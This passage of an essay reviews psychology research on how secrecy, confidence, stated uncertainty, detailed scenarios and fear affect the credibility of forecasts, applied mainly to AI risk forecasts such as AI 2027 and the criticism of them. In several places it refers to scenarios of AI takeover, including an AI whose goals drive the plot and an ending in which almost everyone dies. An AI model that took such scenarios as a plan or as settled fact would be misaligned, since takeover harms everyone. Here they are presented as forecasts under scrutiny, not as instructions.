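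In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two genuine government papers about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. The State Department had produced one of them, and the National Security Council the other. Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes the researchers as saying that the papers argued different sides, and that students were led at random to believe one or the other had been classified. Students who thought the Council's paper had been secret rated its quality 8 out of 11, while those who thought it had always been public rated it 6.89.

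In the third experiment, people again rated a Council document more highly when they thought it was secret. They also judged other people's decisions more favorably when those decisions relied on secret information. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, cites averages of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on an 11-point scale. This gap is about half as large as the one among the students.

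Giving secret information more weight can be reasonable. One of the researchers' explanations, according to Richey, is that secret information is sometimes better, as when an investor knows something the market doesn't. A participant who has only two facts about a politician might sensibly suppose that the hidden one matters more. The students' ratings are harder to defend, because they had the whole paper and its text was the same with or without the stamp. But few students know much about fighter jets in Peru, and people who can't judge an argument have more reason to look for outside clues.

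The evidence is also limited. The first two samples were small, and all three experiments came from one team and were about American foreign policy. Each student in the second experiment read both papers, so a stamp on one may have made the other look worse by contrast. The effect needs a large independent replication, preferably on another topic.

Secrecy can also make readers suspicious. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with official documents about a well-known conspiracy theory. Participants believed the theory more after reading documents with apparent redactions than after reading complete ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the redactions strengthened belief in the theory or only weakened the official rebuttal. An important difference from the Colorado experiments is that Nyhan's participants could see only that something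 was missing, while the Colorado students could read the formerly secret paper.

### People who won't answer

*Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), by Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School, reports seven experiments on withholding personal information. In one, participants chose between two possible dates. The first admitted to very unattractive behavior, such as often failing to tell partners about a sexually transmitted disease. The second gave equally bad answers to some questions and left others blank. The second could be no worse than the first, but most participants preferred the first. Vedantam (2016) explained in a radio report on the research that people who leave such questions blank underestimate how much it lowers others' opinion of them.

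People can distrust someone for withholding an answer even when they don't assume the worst about what it would have been. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), John describes an experiment in which two job applicants were asked for the worst grade they had ever received on an exam. One wrote "F" and the other declined to answer. Participants guessed that the second applicant's worst grade was higher than an F, but still found that applicant less trustworthy and preferred to hire the one who had disclosed the F.

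Another experiment measured this distrust with money. One player received $5 and could pass any part of it to a second player. The researchers tripled the amount passed, and the second player decided how much to return. First players sent less to partners who had refused to answer personal questions than to partners who had answered, and got less back.

The effect is limited to cases where people choose to withhold information, and John says it applies where others expect an answer, most clearly after a direct question. An applicant who has used drugs but isn't asked about it loses nothing by staying quiet, at least in the short run. The missing information must also seem relevant. In the four experiments in *How Concealing Sharing Economy Ratings Undermines Consumers' Trustworthiness and Appeal* (2025), people who hid their Uber passenger rating on an unrelated site, such as a dating site,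 seemed at least as untrustworthy as people who showed a low one. Hiding something less telling, such as a preferred streaming service, did no harm.

### The insider who can't show the evidence

Suppose an employee of an AI company says, "I have seen what the next model can do, but I can't show you." None of these researchers tested such a claim, so its effect on credibility can only be inferred. The withholding experiments and the redaction study seem to fit it better than the secrecy heuristic does.

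The heuristic affected people who could read the secret material. A leaked memo or an internal test result would give readers of an AI forecast something similar, and they might well overrate it, but the employee offers only a conclusion. The students also believed that a government had classified the paper years earlier, for its own reasons. The employee is the one calling the information secret, and someone who had seen nothing could just as easily say the same words. In the earlier model of claims and sources, this makes an unreliable source more likely to make the claim, which weakens it as evidence.

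A journalist who then asks "What did you see?" and gets no answer is in much the same position as the employer with the blank application, because the journalist expects an answer and it would obviously be relevant. But the employee is hiding facts about a machine, not about personal conduct, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement, so the comparison isn't exact. People penalize withholding that looks voluntary, so an employee who names the agreement and describes whatever it permits should lose less trust than one who hints to thousands of followers and then refuses to elaborate.

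The exam-grade experiment suggests that readers could also accept that the company has an impressive model but trust the employee less for teasing them about it.

Nate Soares faced this difficulty in his essay for MIRI on speaking boldly about AI danger. He writes that he is "not at liberty" to share all the details of his dinners with officials, and concedes that this makes his evidence harder to share. He instead cites the public endorsements of his book, which readers can check even though they can't check what happened at the dinners.

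### Why confidence persuades

When people can't examine the evidence, they often judge a claim by how sure the speaker sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. In a 2004 study by Paul Price and Eric Stone, people who compared two financial advisers tended to prefer the one who made more extreme probability judgments, and took the extra confidence as a sign of knowledge.

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, a later test of the idea, explains that the heuristic should matter most when two people can't share their information directly, so that its strength has to come across in how they talk. When an answer can be demonstrated, a person who knows it can win the others over without sounding confident. An insider's secret is an extreme case of the first situation, because the audience can't see the evidence and has little to judge except the insider's manner.

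Relying on how confident others seem works well among people who want the same thing. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* gives the example of a hiring committee looking for the best applicant, and contrasts it with social media influencers who are paid to sell a product and may fake their certainty. It adds that experts on complicated issues such as climate change may be reluctant to sound fully confident, while people with a superficial understanding feel sure. Readers of AI forecasts on social media can face both problems.

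People make some allowance for advisers who are always confident, but not enough. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants relied too much on overconfident advisers and gave too little weight to changes in an adviser's confidence from one question to the next, which were a good guide to accuracy. For readers of AI forecasts, this suggests paying more attention to how an author's confidence varies within a text. An author who is sure that AI will write most software but doubts that it will seize power gives readers some evidence about how likely each claim is to be true, which they don't get from an author who is equally certain of everything.

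### After a confident mistake

Expressing confidence can make a speaker less credible once the audience learns of an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, reports two experiments on this effect. In one, described in The Psychologist, participants heard from a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident, and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

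The researchers attribute this to listeners' concern for calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, supported this explanation with two more experiments, in which people chose between opposing witnesses to an accident. Participants favored witnesses whose level of confidence had been justified, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed.

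An example with invented numbers shows why this is sensible. A well-calibrated witness is wrong 5 percent of the time when certain and 40 percent of the time when only fairly sure. An overconfident witness is wrong 40 percent of the time when certain and 50 percent when fairly sure. A listener initially thinks the two kinds of witness are equally likely. If the witness was certain and turns out to be wrong, the probability that the witness is well calibrated falls from 50 percent to 11 percent. If the witness was only fairly sure, it falls to 44 percent. The mistake lowers the probability much more in the first case because a well-calibrated witness is rarely wrong when certain.

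Participants in these experiments compared two witnesses side by side and learned about the mistake almost at once. Someone who read a forecast in 2024 may have forgotten by 2028 how certain it sounded, or may never hear that it failed. Outside the laboratory, the penalty for overconfidence is therefore probably weaker and comes later, while the credibility gained by sounding certain comes immediately.

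### Uncertainty in words and in numbers

Even if confidence helps a forecaster, admitting uncertainty doesn't necessarily hurt. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018), distinguishes how sure an adviser seems from how uncertain the advice is. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event and made their own forecast. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure," but they didn't dislike advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was "more likely" than another.

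The researchers found that people rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice, except that they disliked it when an adviser who appeared confident added "probably," according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. In a later set of studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between an adviser's estimate and their own. In all but one study, people were at least somewhat more likely to choose the adviser's estimate when it came with a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true figure, though not every difference was statistically significant.

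Research on official statistics has found similar results, with a small loss of trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 4,249 people short texts about subjects such as unemployment, tigers in India and migration. Some texts gave a single figure, while others added a numerical range or a vague statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower." Across the four experiments combined, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the number barely changed with the range and fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the vague statement.

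They also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers of an article on the British labor market saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)." Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions afterwards, those shown the range noticed the uncertainty, but it didn't significantly change their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

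Those figures described the present, and people may be more forgiving of uncertainty about the future, which nobody can know. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this in Britain in May 2020. Some of their 2,309 participants read that about 591 people a day would die of Covid in the coming week. Others read the same forecast with either a range (371 to 1,081) or a vague statement of uncertainty. Another group read about deaths in the previous week. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source, for both past and future deaths. The vague statement lowered trust in the number from 4.12 to 3.76 on a 7-point scale but left trust in the source unchanged.

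In a companion experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, Kerr and colleagues found the same pattern with a statistic about hospital care for Covid. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the same kind of scale, compared with 0.26 points for a vague statement. Expressing uncertainty didn't increase trust in either experiment. The researchers also cite a study in which people who saw a range for future Covid deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. Forecasters who give honest ranges can therefore expect to lose little trust, but they shouldn't expect to gain any.

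The experiments can't show that people dislike uncertainty merely because it is expressed in words, since the vague statement also left out how large the uncertainty was. The word "estimated" did no harm, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

### Soares's advice to speak boldly

Soares argues that warnings about AI work better when people state them with conviction, and his essay gives several pieces of advice that need separate tests. He recommends stating the real fear, such as human extinction, instead of a milder one. He also recommends doing so without embarrassment, because listeners will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. A third recommendation is to appeal to authority by asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs don't.

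The advice about embarrassment has the best support. People rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure," and found confident witnesses more credible until someone exposed a mistake. But the advisers and witnesses were talking about ordinary events. A skeptical listener might see a confident prediction of human extinction as a sign of poor judgment, particularly if the speaker treats as obvious something the listener has never considered.

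The experiments provide little evidence on whether speakers should name their larger fear. They varied how people expressed a claim, whereas Soares recommends making a different claim. In the earlier work on sources, a surprising claim could make its author seem less reliable, which is a possible drawback of his approach. A milder claim can also backfire if listeners sense that the speaker is holding back. Soares says that proposals too mild for the danger can seem "fishy," and the withholding experiments offer some indirect support, since people disliked those who visibly concealed something. But a listener has to notice the concealment, and an official who hears only about nuclear material may not suspect that the speaker is worried about extinction.

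The evidence that appealing to authority helps is weak. Appeals to experts and insiders did poorly in the AI Impacts poll and among conservatives in Engagious's focus groups.

Soares's evidence can't fill these gaps, because nobody received a hedged version of his book for comparison. Many of the endorsements also came through personal connections, such as a friend who had grown up with an economist's son. He reports that a friend who helped draft SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising enough to revise their view slightly, but also pointed out that boldness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

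Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest a version of his advice that keeps the uncertainty. A speaker could say, "I think there is a one in five chance that AI kills everyone, and I am certain that is too high." Here the speaker expresses uncertainty as a probability but states it confidently, a combination that participants accepted in other contexts. "There is some uncertainty, but AI could perhaps pose serious risks" doesn't specify how much doubt the speaker has, and it resembles the vague statements that lowered trust.

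### Certainty about a danger and certainty about a date

Someone can be nearly certain that superintelligence would be disastrous if companies built it with today's methods, yet have no idea whether they will build it in 2029 or 2050. The title of Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses certainty about the outcome but gives no date.

A date is much easier to get wrong in public. In the car accident experiment, the witnesses' mistake about their own activities earlier in the day affected how people judged their testimony about the accident. By analogy, a speaker who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2027 and turns out to be wrong could also lose credibility about the danger, even if the argument for the danger doesn't depend on the date. Giving a range of years would reduce that risk, and the Covid forecasts suggest that the speaker would lose little trust now by doing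 so.

But the range might have to be very wide. Van der Bles and colleagues found that the width of a range made little difference to trust, but their participants may not have known whether a range of unemployment figures was wide or narrow. Anyone can tell that 2028 to 2060 is a wide range. Readers might conclude, perhaps correctly, that the forecaster knows very little, or wrongly infer that they can safely ignore the danger for now.

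Someone who expresses certainty about the danger runs almost no risk of being visibly wrong. Nobody can show that superintelligence would be harmless until someone builds it, and if Soares is right, nobody will survive to confirm his forecast. Listeners therefore can't use the outcome to learn whether his confidence is justified, as they could with the witnesses. They can only examine his reasons and check whether his confidence was justified on smaller questions whose answers are now known.

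## Experiments on detailed scenarios and dire warnings

Forecasters can also make a future convincing by describing it in detail. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. Psychologists have tested whether detail also makes an event seem more likely, and whether a message can be so bleak that people would rather not believe it. Most of their experiments concerned subjects other than AI.

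### Why a longer story can seem more likely

Adding steps to a scenario makes it less likely to come true in full. If ten steps are each 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance. But a reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each one probable, and may conclude that the whole scenario is probable too.

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that even professional forecasters can judge a detailed scenario more likely than one part of it. In 1982 they had questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend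 relations. The second forecast can't be more likely than the first, because any future with both events includes the suspension. But the typical estimate was 0.47 percent for both events and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone.

Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They thought the invasion made the break easier to believe by giving it a cause. In another experiment, 58 percent of students thought a man chosen at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's age with an unrelated man's heart attack, only 29 percent made the error. An extra detail therefore seems most persuasive when it helps explain the outcome, as the details of a good scenario usually do.

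None of the forecasters in Istanbul contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. The group that considered the break alone may not have thought of Poland. In that case, 0.14 percent was too low, and the longer version reminded people of a real danger. The experiment shows that the two averages can't both be right, but not which one was wrong. Readers who learn of a new route to disaster from *AI 2027* can likewise raise their estimate of disaster, but they should still consider disaster by that route less likely than disaster overall.

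The conjunction fallacy depends heavily on the example. In its best-known version, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated this version with 1,032 people. One group estimated that 10 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and another that 19 were bank tellers and feminists. The effect disappeared when the participants read about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated that 18 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 were Republicans and artists.

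*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) points out that most pairs of events don't produce the fallacy, and attributes it to random error in people's judgments. If a pair of events is almost as likely as one of them alone, a small error in either estimate can make the pair seem more likely. This may explain many individual mistakes, but it explains the threefold gap in Istanbul less well, because ordinary random errors should partly cancel out across a group.

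People also make fewer mistakes when they count cases instead of estimating percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 percent gave the second group a higher figure. Only 25 percent did so when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. Readers of a long scenario could similarly imagine 100 futures that start from today and ask how many contain every step of the story, then how many reach the same ending by any route.

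### Imagining an outcome and getting lost in a story

People may judge an event more likely merely because they have imagined it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

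The effect can reverse if the event is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. Those who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. An AI scenario could have either effect. Most readers can picture spies stealing a computer file, but they may struggle to picture a machine that thinks in a language no human can follow.

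Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) studied what happens when readers lose themselves in a story, which they called transportation. Their participants read about a psychiatric patient who kills a young girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story, for instance about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Absorbed readers also marked fewer passages as ringing false. Labeling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

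Absorbed readers may have agreed with the story to begin with, so Green and Brock also told some people to read with detachment. Those readers were less absorbed, and the story affected their beliefs less. This is better evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs.

Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support a modest effect of stories on beliefs. Tom van Laer and colleagues (2014) reviewed 76 articles and found that people who were more absorbed in a story had fewer critical thoughts and agreed with it more. Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard (2016) found an average correlation of about 0.17 between encountering a story and holding the beliefs it promotes, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in those beliefs. Fictional stories were about as persuasive as factual ones.

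A note telling readers that *AI 2027* is only one possible future may therefore do little to weaken the story's effect. But these studies mostly measured general beliefs and attitudes, so they don't show how much an absorbing story would change someone's estimate of the probability that AGI will arrive by a given year.

### A scenario about the reader's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested stories in which the reader is the main character. In two experiments, participants told an AI system about their circumstances, and it wrote the opening of a story about them. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes, while the system suggested a few words whenever they paused. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to US science funding. In the second, with 894,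 it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effects on policy views were less consistent. Compared with the expert's story, the personal one increased support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that more people had already made up their minds about science funding.

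The experiments didn't measure how likely people thought either event was. A person can picture a day without card payments or satellite navigation, want the government to prevent it, and still think it unlikely. The experiments therefore show that a personal story can make a risk feel close, but not that it makes people overestimate the risk.

Detail had mixed effects on credibility, and Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that "more specificity is not always more credible." The 14-month wait was the second most common reason participants gave both for why the science story worked and for why it didn't. Some doubted that anyone would wait so long, and others accepted the wait but doubted that science funding had caused it. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable."

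The warning is sensible, but it rests on participants' comments. The researchers never compared a detailed version of a story with a vague one. Complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, where the stories changed policy views more, so a story can apparently strike some people as far-fetched and still be persuasive on average.

### The dispute over the format of *AI 2027*

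Critics of *AI 2027* say that its coherence takes the place of evidence. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science." The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him find its literary tricks. One is to change the subject. When readers might want to know how the company built a model called Agent-3, they instead learn that the president has seen it in a briefing and that his advisers think AGI is imminent. The briefing makes Agent-3 feel real without explaining how it works.

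Marcus also says the story gives no causal mechanism for its series of increasingly capable models. He exaggerates, since he quotes some of the proposed methods himself, such as training a model on data generated by its other copies. But naming a method doesn't show that it will work, let alone by January 2027.

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, and the writer Jessica Dai raised a related complaint in Reboot's podcast episode *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang wanted to know which parts of the story deserved the most trust, but found it hard to match particular events with the research behind them. Dai recalled high school debates in which one team argued that passing a law would lead to human extinction, the other argued that failing to pass it would, and both had research to support every step of their argument.

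Co-author Scott Alexander thinks many readers overlooked the research. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says the supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate. This only partly answers Huang. According to Lifland, the team put its forecast of computing power more or less directly into the story, and its forecast of the AI's goals also shaped the plot. But the forecasts of when AI would reach each level, and how quickly it would improve after that, mainly explained the team's reasoning. Lifland says moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much rewriting.

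Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, defends the format as a way of thinking. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, he says that two people who write dated scenarios can find the point at which their stories diverge, and so learn when they will be able to tell who was right. Writers who work through events in order also find ideas they would miss in a general argument. In one of the team's war games, players had advanced AI design a reliable lie detector. It made treaties easier to enforce, but the president also used it to test his own people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

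Writing a scenario can also expose a hidden assumption. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a later project in which the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. As they wrote, they realized that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, a problem they could easily have missed in a general call for a treaty. They added a crash program to develop the technology and changed their policy priorities as a result.

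Lifland gives a less convincing example. The team tried to write a happy ending to *AI 2027* that didn't depend on people making AI safe during a pause of two or three months, but nothing they wrote seemed realistic. He considers this a useful discovery about how hard it would be to achieve a good outcome. It may be, but a few writers can also fail to imagine something that later happens.

The AI Futures Project accepts much of the psychological criticism. It warns that people who write a scenario in great detail may overestimate its likelihood, because they can imagine it more easily than the alternatives. It also admits that readers of a story can't tell which steps its writers are sure of, since a narrator can't gracefully say that something happens "with 38% probability."

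### What a low probability for the story leaves open

Marcus multiplies probabilities to argue that the darker ending is unlikely. He supposes that it needs eight developments, each with a 5 percent chance, and treats them as independent for simplicity. The result is about 4 in 100 billion, which he calls "indistinguishable from zero." He is right that many uncertain steps make a story improbable, but his figure is so small mostly because he assumes the steps are independent.

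Each step in *AI 2027* is meant to lead to the next. For example, an AI that can do all of a company's programming makes it more likely that AI will soon do the rest of the company's research. Suppose the first step has a 5 percent chance, as in Marcus's example, but each of the other seven has a 60 percent chance once the previous ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a chance of about 1 in 700. That is more than 30 million times the chance Marcus calculated, although these numbers are just as invented as his.

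Even 1 in 700 would be the chance of only one path to a takeover. A takeover could also happen without a stolen model, in a different year or through a different company. If there were 50 such paths, each with a 1 in 700 chance, and no two could happen together, the chance of a takeover would be about 7 percent. Critics can therefore show that the full story is unlikely without showing that a takeover is unlikely. Describing one plausible route is also not enough to show that a takeover is likely.

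A story that avoids unlikely events can also give a misleading date. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. An author who writes the most likely outcome for each month will always leave it out, even though it has about a 60 percent chance of happening at least once in 30 months. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* similarly calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth." A war, a terrorist attack or a sudden new law could disrupt the next few years, and such surprises can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. The single most likely story can therefore end in 2027 even if the median forecast is 2030 or 2031.

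Many readers missed this distinction. In comments on an AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo protested that the team had never claimed to know when AGI would come. A reader replied that, for better or worse, the number had become the team's "claim to fame." Lifland concedes that the title helped focus attention on the date more than the team had expected.

The forecasters are right that dated steps make a forecast easier to check than a warning that AI could someday be dangerous. Marcus, for example, could pick out particular claims about 2025 and say why he doubted them. But Dai suspects that if a predicted event failed to happen on time, the forecasters would say that the general trend still held. They can reduce that suspicion by saying in advance which steps matter and how late each can be before it counts as a failure. The supplements also need separate checking, since critics found errors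 in the timeline model.

The British government's science office, GO-Science, has tried a format that readers are less likely to mistake for a prediction. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures for testing policies, and says the real future will include elements of each. This should make readers less likely to fix on one story. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warned policymakers about that danger and about "exotic or emotionally fraught scenarios." But five futures without probabilities are harder to prove wrong than one story with dates. Kokotajlo also wants readers to have many scenarios to compare, but his team's contest for new ones drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

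### When a dire warning makes people doubt the danger

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) proposed that bleak messages about climate change can make some people more skeptical of it. Many people believe that people basically get what they deserve. A disaster that kills innocent children contradicts this belief, and people can protect the belief by doubting the disaster.

In one experiment, 97 students read one of two newspaper-style articles about climate change. Both began with the same facts, but one ended with catastrophic consequences and the other with possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more skeptical of global warming after the bleak ending and less skeptical after the hopeful one.

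In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested the world is either just or unjust. They then watched frightening videos about global warming. People who had unscrambled the just-world sentences were more skeptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

Both experiments were small, and neither isolated the effect of a dire tone. In the first, the hopeful article contained information about solutions that the bleak one lacked. In the second, everyone saw frightening videos, so it shows at most that people with different beliefs react differently to them. The experiments suggest why two readers might react in opposite ways to the darker ending of *AI 2027*, in which almost everyone dies because of decisions made by a few people. But nobody has shown that belief in a just world affects how people respond to AI forecasts.

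A much larger study found that a gloomy message can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven ways of communicating about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented facts about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. A control group read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

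The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percent, more than any other approach. Belief in climate change rose by only 2.3 percent under the most effective approach, which made the problem feel closer to home. The researchers also gave people a tedious task, searching through pages of numbers, and paid for a real tree for each page completed. The gloomy message reduced the number of trees people earned.

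The comparison text was a passage from a novel, so the results don't show how readers would have responded to the same climate facts in a calm style. The number-screening task measures patience as well as concern for the climate. But the large effect on sharing suggests how a dramatic AI forecast could reach millions of people without convincing many of them. Someone who counts only views and shares could easily overestimate how many people believe the forecast.

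### Fear and something to do about it

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a theory of why fear sometimes persuades people and sometimes makes them turn away. In her theory, people first judge whether a danger is serious and likely to affect them. If it isn't, they ignore the message. If it is, they become afraid and consider whether they could do anything that would work. Those who find such a remedy try to deal with the danger, while the others try to deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is trying to manipulate them.

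In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. The scarier booklets made students more concerned but didn't noticeably increase the number who got vaccinated. Some students also received a campus map showing the health center, along with advice on fitting a visit into their week. About 28 percent of them got the shot, compared with about 3 percent of those without the map and advice.

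Later studies suggest that frightening messages work better when they offer a remedy, but differ on whether they work without one. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't. They found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) used stricter criteria, including only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured behavior. Only six qualified, and in those a greater threat changed behavior only when people also had an effective response.

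Most of this research concerns health, where a person can get a vaccine or stop smoking. Individual readers can do much less about superintelligence. In his warning about office jobs, Shumer suggests spending an hour a day with the best AI models. In *AI 2027*, the future of humanity depends on whether a small committee votes six to four to slow down or six to four to continue. Huang objected that the story gave readers little sense of what they could do, and said that a friend who worked in AI safety had found it depressing. The *AI 2027* team has since worked on a scenario showing how it thinks the US government should act.

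Witte's theory may also help explain the Oxford experiment on AI, in which readers found a frightening article less credible than one about efforts to reduce the danger. The hopeful article may have given them less reason to protect themselves by doubting the message. But a remedy makes a warning easier to accept whether or not the warning is true. A workable treaty, for example, would be a good reason to think people could prevent an AI takeover, but it wouldn't be evidence that a takeover will happen without one.

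## How accurate dramatic forecasts have proved

Dramatic forecasts about climate change go back further than those about AGI, so more of their dates have passed. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. Forecasts from before 2000 put it an average of 22 years away, and later ones 21 years. These figures come from the summary by Rode and Fischbeck's university, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021).

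About 43 percent of the forecasts did not mention uncertainty. Those that did were less visible online, judging by the number of search results. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 percent of their forecasts, and non-scientists in fewer than half of theirs. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may favor non-scientists because they sound certain, rather than because of any dislike of science. A web search for such forecasts will therefore return an unusually confident sample.

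### Why forecasts of the end always seem to fail

Nobody can record a success for a forecast that humanity will die out. As Rode puts it, truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure." Suppose one forecaster correctly judges that there is a 20 percent chance of extinction by a certain date, and another simply guesses the same number. If humanity survives, the two look equally wrong, and if it doesn't, nobody is left to compare them. Survival refutes anyone who was certain of extinction, but it is little evidence of whether 20 percent was a good estimate.

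Many of the climate forecasts predict events that people would survive and could record, such as the collapse of an ecosystem. Rode and Fischbeck single out Prince Charles, who repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted, and set a new date after the old one had passed. Conditional warnings like these are hard to grade, because whoever made them can always say that people did just enough to prevent the disaster.

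Rode and Fischbeck collected only dramatic forecasts, so the 48 failures also don't show that dramatic forecasts fail more often than sober ones. Catastrophes are rare, so most predictions that give a date for one will fail, whatever their tone. Some sober climate projections failed too, such as the sea-level estimates that Brysse and colleagues found to be too low.

If a forecast of AI takeover comes true, there may be no one left to check it, as with a forecast of extinction. Evidence of the forecaster's accuracy therefore has to come from predictions of earlier, smaller steps, such as a test score or a theft, that people can still check. Rode similarly advises forecasters to show that they can make small predictions before expecting others to believe their big ones.

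### Famous experts and lucky calls

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. On average, the experts barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. The experts most in demand with the media were also more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock did not measure emotional language, but it often accompanies confidence and fame in forecasts that spread widely.

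In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) found that economists who had correctly predicted more extreme outcomes had worse forecasting records overall. They used the Wall Street Journal's regular survey of economists and counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average.

In a hypothetical profession of 1,000 economists, 100 predict a crash in half of all years, whatever the evidence, and the other 900 rarely predict one. When a crash comes, 50 of the reckless economists and perhaps 27 of the cautious ones have predicted it. The reckless economists make up a tenth of the profession but about two-thirds of those who predicted the crash, whom journalists now want to interview.

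Two of the AI forecasters had an earlier success of this kind. Aschenbrenner had anticipated the Covid crash, and Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had described the coming years one by one. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that a reader who missed the post's date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Because the post made many separate claims, it is better evidence of skill than one lucky call about Covid. But people remember it because it held up, and nobody kept a list of the similar posts from 2021 that didn't. Lifland has a stronger credential, since he ranked first in a RAND forecasting program, where failures count as well as successes.

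### *Situational Awareness* after two years

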